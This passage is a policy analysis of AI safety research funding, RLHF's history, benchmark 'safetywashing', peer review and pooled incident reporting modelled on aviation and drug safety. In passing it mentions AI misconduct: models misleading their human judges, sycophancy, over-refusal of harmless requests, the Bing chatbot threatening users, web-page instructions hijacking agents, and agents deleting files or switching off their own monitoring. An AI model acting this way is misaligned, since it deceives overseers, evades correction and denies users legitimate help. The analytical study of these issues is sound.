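| 2023 | AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | One-off starting pool |
| 2023 | OpenAI's own grants | $10 million | One-off |
| 2025 | FAR.AI | Over $30 million | Commitments from several funders |
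| 2025–26 | Alignment Project | £27 million | One funding round, mostly for projects of six months to two years |
| 2026 | Resolution | $108 million, plus up to $52 million | Single grant, period not stated |
| 2026 | CAISI | About $11 million | Annual budget, mainly for testing and standards |
| 2026 | NSF, all AI research | Over $700 million | Annual spending, mostly on other subjects |

These sums can't simply be added up or plotted as a trend, because they cover different periods and some donors funded several of them. If Resolution spends its base grant over four years, it will spend $27 million a year, the same as the White House's request for CAISI and nearly three times what NSF's programme had each year for new grants.

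### Why donations depend on the value of AI companies

Many of the people who pay for AI safety research own shares in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first big funding round, announced in 2021, and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt also invested. Moskovitz now funds safety research through Good Ventures and Coefficient, Schmidt through Schmidt Sciences, and Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another of FAR.AI's backers. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, held about 26% of the company after its 2025 restructuring, a stake then worth around $130 billion.

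Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so much of this wealth cannot fund grants until the companies go public. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Berger expects AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. That projection covers all causes, and safety would get only a part. Resolution already hopes to receive some of this money.

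Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how much those companies are worth. For example, Coefficient funds Redwood Research with a $36 million grant, and OpenAI brought in Redwood to investigate a serious incident involving OpenAI's agents. There is no sign that donors' shareholdings affected the work. Still, a foundation whose wealth is in AI companies' shares would lose money if the research it funds showed that those companies' products were unsafe.

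A major AI accident might also lower share prices and shrink grant budgets just when safety research was most urgent. (A smaller budget would matter less if shares fell because AI progress had stalled.) Something similar happened in November 2022, when the FTX Future Fund, a large new funder of AI safety and other long-term causes, collapsed within days along with the cryptocurrency exchange that paid for it. Some researchers lost money they had been promised. Donors can reduce this risk by selling their shares when they can and investing the proceeds elsewhere. Government grants also help, since tax revenue doesn't depend on two or three companies.

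### Is government a good funder?

Federal grants are small compared with company budgets. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, 250 times the cost of NSF's programme. But most of that money went on making better models, and a public funder doesn't have to match it. It has to pay for useful work that companies skip, which for theory or test design mostly means paying salaries. The size of grants matters more for experiments on the largest models, where $300,000 a year covers little of the cost. For those experiments, access to models and computing may be worth more than a bigger grant.

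Speed is a more serious problem. NSF aims to tell applicants the result within six months, about as long as the Alignment Project took from launch to awards. AI Forge had no active projects 13 months after the Action Plan recommended it, enough time for Coefficient to complete its six-week process nine times. Some of the delay allows for outside review and protection against conflicts of interest, and it does little harm to a mathematician with a four-year grant. AI Forge, however, combines a slow start with projects of at most a year, which is too short to support a doctoral student through a thesis.

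NSF grants also carry political risk. The White House has asked Congress to cut NSF by more than half, and the administration has removed the agency's governing board. AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026) reports that NSF's acting head leaves at the end of 2026 and that a Senate committee has cancelled its vote on the nominee for director. An executive order also requires the agency to call AI "super intelligence". Congress has so far protected most of NSF's total funding, but not how it is distributed. It said that no directorate should fall more than 5% below its 2024 level, but Widder finds that all six traditional directorates did. Researchers who plan their careers around federal safety grants have reason to worry, as do those who rely on a single foundation, though the risks differ.

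Public money may also replace private money instead of adding to it. NSF's programme probably did this in a small way, since Open Philanthropy's $5 million would most likely have gone to AI safety research anyway. At most $15 million was new to the field. Public grants can also attract private money, and DARPA hopes AI Forge will reduce the risk of its research problems enough for companies to invest in them. Nobody has measured which effect is larger in AI safety, but economists have studied the question in other fields.

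### Evidence from medicine and energy

The effect of a research grant is hard to measure because agencies and companies both tend to invest in promising fields. Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat, in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019), addressed this problem by using an unusual feature of how the US National Institutes of Health awards grants. Committees of scientists, each covering an area of science, score the applications. Separate institutes, each responsible for certain diseases, then fund them in order of rank until the money runs out. An application's chances therefore depend partly on which unrelated applications it competes with, so some research areas get more money than others of equal quality, more or less by luck.

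An extra $10 million in federal grants for a research area led to a net increase of 2.7 patents by drug and biotechnology companies. That figure accounts for companies that cut back their own research in the area because the government was funding it, so public money did not simply replace private research.

In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) studied Department of Energy grants to small companies. Officials rank the applicants, so Howell could compare companies that narrowly won with companies that narrowly lost. A first grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from roughly 10% to 19%, and also increased its patents and revenue. A later grant of $1 million did much less. Howell argues that the first grant helps because it pays for a prototype, which shows investors whether the technology works.

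Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, looked at who benefits from the same department's grants. Only some states top up federal grants with their own money, so similar companies end up with different amounts. For every patent that the recipients produced, other people and companies produced three more, about 60% of them in the United States. This is good evidence that research has large spillovers.

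Applying these numbers to AI safety would be a mistake. All three studies count patents, and safety researchers seldom patent a theorem or a test. An AI patent may well describe a more capable system, so counting patents could make faster capabilities progress look like a success for safety funding. Drug companies also use public research because they can sell the resulting drugs, while a frontier developer has much less reason to adopt a safety method that makes its product slower or more expensive.

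Howell's result depends on companies being short of cash, which is true of a new safety non-profit but not of OpenAI or Google. For the non-profits, it suggests that many small early grants might do more than a few big ones. Resolution's grant is a bet on the opposite approach, and its founders would say that separate $150,000 grants can't build a critical mass of researchers and computing.

NSF could copy Howell's method by following up the proposals that narrowly missed a safety grant in 2023 and 2024. But it planned only about 18 awards. Even with the Alignment Project's shortlist added, the sample would be far smaller than the thousands of applicants in Howell's data, and only a very large effect would be detectable.

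## Open publication and peer review: the example of learning from human feedback

Public funding of open safety research is meant to make AI systems safer, and counting papers or patents doesn't show whether it does. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a useful test case. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an influential version in 2017, partly out of concern that AI systems might pursue the wrong goals. The method later became a standard step in building commercial chat assistants. Critics argue that RLHF did more to speed up AI development than to make AI safe.

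### How the method works

It is hard to write a formula for a good answer or a well-executed backflip, but people can usually tell which of two attempts is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, turned such judgements into a training signal. Three processes run side by side:

1. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one.
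2. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score that predicts which one people will choose.
3. The AI system practises, and training strengthens whatever behaviour the reward model scores highly.

If two clips have total scores *R*₁ and *R*₂, the reward model puts the chance that a person prefers the first at

*P* = e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂).

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scored option a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

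Learning from preferences was already an established academic subject when Christiano and colleagues made it work with large neural networks on much harder tasks. People judged less than 1% of what the system did, because a reward model trained on their judgments scored the rest. Contractors typically took three to five seconds per comparison, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

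For a chatbot, people compare written answers instead of clips. The reward model learns what people approve of, which is useful, but people sometimes approve of answers that are flattering or confidently wrong.

### From the 2017 paper to ChatGPT

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that most researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He wanted a basic version working so that people could study its failures and fix them. A first attempt with language models in mid-2017 looked unpromising. Geoffrey Irving's team at OpenAI completed a working version in 2019, and Christiano then led a follow-up that brought it close to production quality. OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly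 users by January 2023.

### Did the research speed up AI?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Christiano's essay appeared, argued against RLHF in the comments. He said RLHF was almost the only important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. ChatGPT then set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Habryka estimated that this race added about $10 billion to investment in AI.

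Christiano replied that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it was worth money to them, and that training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He guessed that his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 sped up the arrival of powerful AI by "a few days".

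Christiano and Habryka disagreed less than it sounded. Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT sped up AI by one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, so his estimate for RLHF alone would be at least four to eight weeks.

An experiment could settle part of this. A company could train one copy of a language model with RLHF and another on sample conversations, give both the same chat interface, and see which one customers keep using. The comparisons available in 2023 were much weaker:

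- OpenAI had two similar models, of which only the newer used full RLHF, and Christiano considered the difference modest. But the older model had also learned from answers that people rated highly, and the newer one may have had better data.
- Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened users in early 2023. Habryka took it as a sign of what happens without RLHF, relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Other commenters blamed careless training.

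It also matters how soon somebody else would have used the method. Habryka thought only Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, had built its own RLHF system. But DeepMind announced Sparrow, a chatbot that learned from human feedback, two months before ChatGPT came out, so OpenAI probably could not have delayed such products for long by holding back its own chatbot. Sparrow doesn't show what would have happened without the 2017 research, though, because DeepMind researchers had helped write that paper and Irving had since moved to DeepMind.

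Neither estimate is specifically about publication. OpenAI and DeepMind could have used their own method without publishing it. Secrecy would mainly have kept RLHF from smaller developers and from academics who wanted to find its flaws. Publishing therefore probably did little to advance capabilities, and Habryka's argument works better as an objection to doing the research at all.

The safety benefit is harder to judge. RLHF helps assistants follow instructions and refuse many harmful requests, which is a real improvement on a model that only continues the text it receives. Christiano also argues that researchers need a basic solution before they can study harder problems, such as a model that learns to mislead the people judging it. But he accepts that RLHF can leave behaviour that looks fine but isn't, and that improving it does not automatically count as progress on alignment. The everyday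 benefits are fairly clear, but they are weak evidence that the method will keep much more capable systems under control.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

If a method makes models both safer and more capable, researchers need to tell the two effects apart. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether standard safety benchmarks can do this. The title refers to presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

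The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics and medical questions. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical technique, to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation between models, and they used it as each model's capability score. They measured how closely the capability ranking matched the ranking on each safety benchmark, where a correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. The ability tests correlated with each other at about 0.68 on average.

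| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get past safeguards | −0.31 |
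| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely, including MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which reward the kind of answer that RLHF trains models to give. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable. RLHF may contribute to this, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern was almost as strong (−0.66) in models without chat training.

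A benchmark that correlates highly with capabilities can still be useful, because more capable models may really be more truthful. But a high correlation suggests that companies will reduce the problem anyway as they build better models, so a public funder should probably spend its money elsewhere. NSF did this when it ruled out work that only improved accuracy. Ren and colleagues list grant applications among the causes of safetywashing, since researchers can relabel capability work to please a funder. They want every new safety benchmark to be published with its capability correlation, and funders could easily require this.

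A negative correlation can also mislead. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 simply because it knows enough to help with weapon design. That is a real danger, but it doesn't mean GPT-5's developers took less care.

The models in the 2024 study are long out of date, but newer work finds similar problems. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to other tests meant to measure the same quality. More capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result companies report for a new model, ranked models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. Refusal of harmful requests was distinct from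 capability, but models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that eight safety benchmarks measured three separate abilities across 134 models. One was strictness in refusing, so a developer could raise its scores on several benchmarks just by making a model refuse more. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. They found that answering "unsafe" every time scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested, because the scoring formula gives no direct credit for recognising safe behaviour. They also compared 18 models on three agent-safety benchmarks and got three different rankings.

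### What peer review adds and what it costs

Outsiders could find these faults because the benchmarks were public. Peer review organises this kind of checking. Experts who had no part in the work read it before a journal or conference accepts it, and they can demand missing comparisons, a fuller account of the methods, or weaker claims. A company can publish a blog post without such a review, though a popular post may attract plenty of criticism.

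Peer review takes time. The 2017 paper appeared online in June and at a conference in December. OpenAI's paper on using RLHF to make language models follow instructions came out in March 2022 and was presented at the same conference in the week ChatGPT launched. Preprints let people read the work sooner, but before reviewers have checked it.

Reviewers also have too much to do. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) surveys ten leading conferences, which accepted about 6,900 papers in 2020 and 20,200 in 2025. Reviewers cannot repeat a company's tests of an unreleased model either.

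The new Alignment Journal is trying to fix some of this. It began inviting papers in 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Private donors fund it. Christiano and Irving are advisers, and its editors include Van Roy, who has a grant from the Alignment Project and leads a team at Google DeepMind. Conflicts of interest will be hard to avoid in such a small field.

The Alignment Journal intends to pay reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 per paper, with more for good and prompt work. A reviewer will also write a public summary of each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses. The organisers tried both ideas on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, at about $850 per paper. First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer authors' responses. For the journal, the organisers consider about $3,000 per paper reasonable, compared with the $50,000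 to $200,000 they estimate a typical American research paper costs to produce. Review would then add 1.5% to 6% to the cost of the research, which a public funder could sensibly include in its grants. Payment won't attract most government researchers, including those at UK AISI, because they can't accept it.

The journal won't review all safety research. It normally rejects benchmark papers without review, along with tests of dangerous capabilities that offer no theoretical advance. It also requires nearly every paper to be public already as a preprint, so it can't check results that a company wants to keep confidential.

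### How much research is reviewed and published

Peer-reviewed safety research has grown quickly. Silva used a language model to classify 69,290 conference papers by title and abstract, and counted 34 on safety in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Most were on interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 were mainly about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, which are the risks that developers' own safety policies emphasise. The number that address these topics at all is probably higher, because each paper could have only one main topic. Silva mainly criticises the field for neglecting racial harm, and found that none of the safety abstracts named Black communities.

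*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviews only peer-reviewed papers and acknowledges that this excludes a significant part of the field, including discussions on specialist forums.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted 383 safety and reliability papers from five leading AI companies and 795 from six American universities, all from between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies concentrated on training and testing models before release. Only 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial use, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. Academics who get access to a company's records of what happens after release often need the company's approval to publish. Strauss and colleagues also say that companies increasingly keep findings to themselves. That is plausible, but a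 count of published papers can't show how much remains unpublished.

### Delayed, partial and confidential publication

Companies can also publish late, publish in part, or show their results only to trusted reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats safety research as a shared interest even among competitors, at least outside "areas of sensitive intellectual property". It also calls for giving independent evaluators secure access.

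Delaying publication makes sense for flaws that somebody can fix, and security researchers often give a software company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. The benefit of delay is less clear for a general method or a whole model. In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 but held back the full model, which it released in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The caution may have worked or may have been unnecessary.

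A study can leave out hazardous details and still keep much of its value. WMDP, the weapons-knowledge benchmark in the table, was released with sensitive material removed, so anyone can use it to test ways of making models forget dangerous information. The drawback is that the benchmark is less precise. Its scores follow general capability so closely that they are little help in judging whether a model is unusually dangerous for its level of ability, although this may simply be because dangerous knowledge grows along with other knowledge.

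Review by vetted experts is the most promising option for private models. A government body could let these experts repeat a company's tests, read the full results and publish their conclusions, including whether the company's redactions were justified. The public would get an independent check but would not see the full results, and would have to trust reviewers from a small field where many have worked for the companies.

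None of these restrictions would have slowed RLHF much. OpenAI and DeepMind already had the method, and a reviewer in 2017 would have had little reason to classify research on training a simulated robot to do a backflip as hazardous.

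## Pooled reporting through a neutral body in aviation and drug safety

In pooled reporting, several organisations send reports to one body they trust, which combines them and returns the lessons to all. This lets companies learn from each other's failures without publishing them. American aviation has two large pools. Pilots and other workers send accounts of mistakes to NASA, the US space agency, and airlines send flight data to MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government. European drug companies have pooled data from old animal tests in much the same way.

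### Why pilots report to NASA

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, after a misunderstanding between the pilots and air traffic control. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots told their company, but the airlines had no system for sharing such reports, according to NASA (2021). AOPA, an American pilots' association, says the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, heard about the near miss but didn't know what to do with the information.

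The FAA set up its own reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months, according to AOPA. Pilots had good reason not to report, because the FAA could suspend their licences for the mistakes it wanted them to describe. Their union told the FAA that another body would have to receive the reports, and suggested NASA. NASA already had researchers who studied human error in flying, and it had no power to punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. NASA runs it, while the FAA helps to pay for it and waives some penalties for people who report.

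### How a report becomes a warning

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the process:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker writes down what happened. The reporter's name and address go on a strip at the top of the form.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can send a warning, without names, to whoever is able to fix it.
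3. The analysts group reports about the same event and pick some for closer study. They may phone the reporter with questions, so NASA can't delete the name straight away.
4. NASA removes anything that would identify the reporter, a step known as de-identification. It sends the strip back to the reporter as proof of filing and destroys the original report.
5. The de-identified account goes into a database that anyone can search.

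The reporter may need that strip later. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still make a formal finding against the pilot. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate, provided that:

- the violation was accidental;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of the rules in the previous five years;
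- the pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot should have noticed it.

The promise doesn't cover reckless pilots or those who have caused a crash, and it doesn't prevent lawsuits. But it gives an ordinary pilot who has strayed from the assigned altitude a selfish reason to file a report. The pilot may face a penalty even without reporting, and filing is free and protects against it.

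NASA had received 2,068,784 reports by the end of 2023 and sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports. Many of the hazards are mundane. In 2023, an alert led the FAA to confirm that two of its charts disagreed about a holding pattern, the loop aircraft fly while waiting, near a radio beacon called Gipper. A crew could have turned one way while controllers expected it to turn the other. The FAA notified controllers in Chicago and arranged to correct the charts. AOPA also credits ASRS reports with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation and tasks during take-off, landing and other critical parts of a flight.

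NASA cannot make anyone fix a hazard. It has also had trouble keeping up with the reports, which averaged about 400 a month when the system began and 8,841 a month in 2023. Some years ago the system's director told InvestigateWest, a news organisation, that funding had been flat since 1997 and that only 20% of reports were fully processed.

### How airlines pool flight data

The FAA and the airlines started a second pool in 2007, called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). Airlines contribute recordings from their aircraft and safety reports from their employees. MITRE combines these with radar and other data to reconstruct what happened on a flight. It can then look for patterns that no single airline would notice, such as an approach to one airport that gives many crews trouble.

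Under the rules in ASIAS's *About*, members take part voluntarily, and nobody may use the data to punish them or for any purpose except safety. Each airline owns the data it submits, and other members cannot see it directly. In return, airlines get benchmarks comparing their operations with a de-identified average. MITRE has no commercial interest in the results, so rival airlines can trust it more easily.

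According to MITRE, ASIAS grew from four airlines in October 2007 to 46, which accounted for more than 99% of US airline operations. ASIAS now lists 45 commercial airlines, four manufacturers and many smaller operators as members.

Confidentiality limits who can use the pooled data. As of 2021, the FAA did not give its own safety inspectors the national trends from ASIAS, which could have improved their work. Accident investigators get summaries case by case, under a 2012 agreement described by the Flight Safety Foundation.

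In October 2026 the FAA exempted from freedom of information requests most of what companies voluntarily submit through the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, the successor to ASIAS's executive board. The protection can last indefinitely (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*). It does not cover possible crimes, deliberate falsification or reckless conduct, and the FAA can still publish de-identified findings.

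In its *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025), the FAA argued that companies would be reluctant to share unconfirmed hazards if the public might see them. That is a sensible reason to keep those reports confidential. But the order would also keep confidential whether a company has adopted the safety improvements the team recommended, and it's harder to see why the public shouldn't know that an airline has ignored one.

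### Do these systems prevent accidents?

Commercial flying in the United States has become more than 40 times safer over several decades, according to industry figures in the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2022). Pooled reporting probably contributed, but nobody can say how much, because airlines also got better engines, better simulators and equipment that warns pilots of other aircraft. Even after the TWA crash, the effect of pooled reporting is hard to isolate, because the FAA also ordered airlines to install alarms that sound when an aircraft flies too close to the ground.

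A fairer test would compare airlines that joined ASIAS early with those that joined late. Fatal crashes are too rare for this, so researchers would have to count warning signs such as unstable landings. Now that nearly every airline is a member, they would also have to rely on old data.

The number of reports can be a misleading measure of how often incidents happen, because it depends on people's willingness to report them. In January 2025, an Army helicopter hit a passenger jet near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026), Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the collision, says that airline pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and planes near the airport through one of the main reporting programmes between February 2020 and October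 2024. That is about 18 a year, whereas position data showed that helicopters and planes came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically about 390 times a month.

Many of those 390 encounters were presumably legal and uneventful. A much stricter measure counted helicopters on two nearby routes that came within 500 feet of a plane. That still happened 5.6 times a month, nearly four times as often as pilots reported a close call through that programme.

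Better reporting alone might not have prevented the collision. ASIAS had access to the data behind the figure of 390, but nobody there was actively monitoring it. The airline that operated the jet belonged to ASIAS but couldn't see the data, and the Army wasn't a member. Helicopter crews often didn't learn that they had set off a collision alarm in an airliner, and one operator changed its procedures once it found out. After a near miss in 2013, controllers proposed moving the helicopter route, but the FAA did not act.

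Price (2026) points out in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that there was also no agreed definition of a close encounter, and ASIAS's first estimates conflicted with later ones. The NTSB wants the FAA to define the term and publish a database of close encounters. Publication should do little to discourage pilots from reporting, since radar records aircraft positions whether or not pilots report an encounter. The same hazards persisted in November 2026, according to a National Academies study covered by Daleo (2026) in *New Report Highlights Continued Aviation Safety Concerns at Reagan National*.

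Pooled reporting can also miss hazards that a manufacturer has not disclosed, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused an automatic system to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manual, so before the first crash pilots could hardly have reported it as a hazard. Boeing had also known since 2017 that a cockpit warning about disagreeing sensors did not work on most of the planes, but did not tell the airlines or the FAA until after the first crash.

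Some American pilots wrote to ASRS about the MAX in November 2018, and one complained that the manual was badly inadequate. The FAA had stronger evidence from its own analysis that December, which estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, yet it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one. A pool of user reports can't replace an independent examination of what the manufacturer knows, or a regulator that is willing to ground a plane.

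### Drug companies share old animal tests

Airlines don't compete on who has the fewest near misses, so they lose little by sharing data about them. Drug companies shared data closer to their core business in eTOX, a European project that ran from 2010 to 2016. Thirteen of them pooled unpublished results from animal tests of drugs and drug candidates. Many of the reports were archived on paper or as scanned files, and were hard to search even for the company that owned them.

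The companies sent their data to Lhasa Limited, a British non-profit that makes software for predicting whether chemicals are toxic. Each company chose which studies to contribute and could restrict access to sensitive ones. A compound's chemical structure was often the most sensitive part, because rivals could learn from it what a company was working on. The pool consisted mainly of older studies, and outsiders could not see most of it.

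By the end of the project, the database held about 8,000 studies on nearly 2,000 compounds. Every report first had to be converted into a common vocabulary, since two laboratories might describe the same liver damage in different words. Researchers could then look up the harm caused by compounds similar to a new drug candidate. The project also built computer models that predict toxicity from a compound's structure. These models can help a company drop a bad candidate sooner and perhaps test on fewer animals, but there is little evidence on whether they have made medicines safer.

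Public money helped to start the pool. The European Union paid the universities and small companies that took part, while the drug companies contributed data and staff time. Joining was attractive to the drug companies because the studies were already paid for and each company got access to far more data than it contributed. Data on a toxic compound that one company had abandoned was of little use to that company, but could keep a rival from repeating the mistake.

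### Would a pool work for AI developers?

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information. It suggests that developers might similarly share their risk thresholds, meaning the test results or other signs that should trigger extra precautions. The comparison is reasonable for thresholds but less convincing for incidents and test results, because frontier AI lacks several of the conditions that helped the older pools in aviation and drug safety.

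| Condition | Aviation and drug safety | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient can't punish | NASA, MITRE and Lhasa are not regulators | Achievable, through a non-profit or a government testing institute |
| Contributors gain something | Waived penalties, benchmarks, rivals' studies | Rivals' reports, but few penalties to waive |
| One contributor can hide among many | 45 airlines and a huge number of aviation workers | A handful of developers |
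| Old data stay useful | Aircraft fly for decades, and a compound's toxicity doesn't change | Developers replace models within months |
| Everyone uses the same terms | Mostly, after much work | No agreed incident categories |
| The data reveal little to rivals | True of near misses, and of old drugs once structures are hidden | Often false of test results |

Anonymity is almost impossible with so few AI developers. If five developers report their incidents and the pool publishes an average of 15, the total is 75, so a developer that reported 10 can work out that the other four reported 65. With only two members, each could calculate the other's exact number. An unusual incident may identify the company even without numbers, especially if the product is well known.

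An AI pool would therefore have to rely more on contracts and legal protection than on de-identification. Congress took a similar approach to cyber threats in 2015 by legally protecting companies that share technical warnings. A pool could also collect reports from the many businesses that use AI systems, or from individual employees, as ASRS does. Their numbers would make reports harder to trace to a source, though they know less than developers do about why a model failed.

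Waived penalties would be a weak reward for AI developers for now, because many of the incidents worth reporting break no rule. Pilots value the FAA's promise to waive penalties because the FAA enforces many rules. Laws that require some AI incident reports may change this. Until then, access to rivals' reports is the better reward, as it was in eTOX.

Slow review is also a problem. ASRS analysts can take five working days just to read a report, and the airline in the Washington collision often reviewed its collision alarms months after they happened. An AI model might be out of date by then. But many weaknesses outlast the model they were first found in. For example, hidden instructions on a web page can hijack AI agents from several developers. A pool that sorted incidents by cause rather than by model would stay useful for longer.

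The pool would also need common definitions. If one developer logged every successful attempt to get past its safeguards and another logged only those that led to harm, the more careful company would look worse. Members could start with a few events that are easy to recognise, such as an agent deleting files without permission or switching off its own monitoring. AI developers have an advantage over airlines in the 1970s because their systems can automatically record what a model does, so they could count some failures without relying on people to report them. But those records contain customers' private conversations, so the pool would have to protect users as well as companies.

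The hardest obstacle to sharing is developers' concern about revealing capabilities, since rivals can learn what a model can do even from an incident report. Developers could copy eTOX by starting with retired models and letting an intermediary hold the raw records. The intermediary could use them to build something every member wants, such as a filter that detects known attacks, without showing any company another's data. However, findings about a retired model lose value faster than findings about a chemical, so developers would eventually have to share findings about newer models.

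### Insurance as a route to sharing

A company can stay out of a voluntary pool and still enjoy many of its benefits. Compulsory insurance could prevent that. Trout proposes that a few large developers be required to buy cover for catastrophic accidents from a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is an insurer owned by the companies it covers. The members of a mutual pay for each other's losses, so each has a financial reason to care whether the others are safe. Trout would not let a developer satisfy the requirement with an insurer it owns alone.

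Insurers can already refuse cover to companies that don't follow certain safety practices. A mutual insurer could also require its members to report incidents to it in confidence as a condition of cover, and then pass on the lessons. American nuclear operators have a similar arrangement, in which their mutual insurer takes account of inspections by the institute they founded after Three Mile Island.

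A mutual could also fund joint research and share the results, as insurers in other industries have done with safety research. For the safety method that costs 10 in the earlier example, a mutual could charge each of the five developers 2, and all five would gain. Because the mutual also pays claims from injured members of the public, some of the public's benefit would reach it as lower claims. Those savings might persuade members to fund the method even if it cost 25, which they would otherwise refuse to pay.

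There are good reasons to doubt the proposal. Companies may take less care when an insurer covers their losses, and Trout acknowledges cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged clients to hide information. A mutual might also want to keep incidents secret, because a frank report could help people suing its members. With only five members, it couldn't spread a very large loss far, particularly if the same flaw affected all their models. Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear without a legal mandate, so it depends on legislators, who could instead require developers to share incident reports directly.

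## The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as a precedent

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects American companies from some legal risks when they warn each other or the government about cyberattacks. People who want AI developers to share more safety data often suggest it as a model. The Act removed much of the legal risk, but the number of participants in the government's sharing system fell by about two-thirds between 2020 and 2024. The Act has also expired more than once.

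### Why companies were afraid to share

A bank that spots an attack can help other banks by describing it, but those banks are its competitors. Before the Act, lawyers advised some companies that sharing such information might breach antitrust law. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal antitrust law, tried to reassure companies in a joint statement that the law did not, and should not, prevent them from sharing genuine security warnings. The agencies reasoned that information about attacks is highly technical and very different from information about prices or output, according to Mondaq's *DOJ and FTC Issue Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information*.

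The statement expressed only the two agencies' views. States could still sue under their own antitrust laws, and private companies could still sue for triple damages. Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) noted that the statement offered no safe harbour, which was a major reason companies wanted legislation. Congress passed the Act 20 months after the statement.

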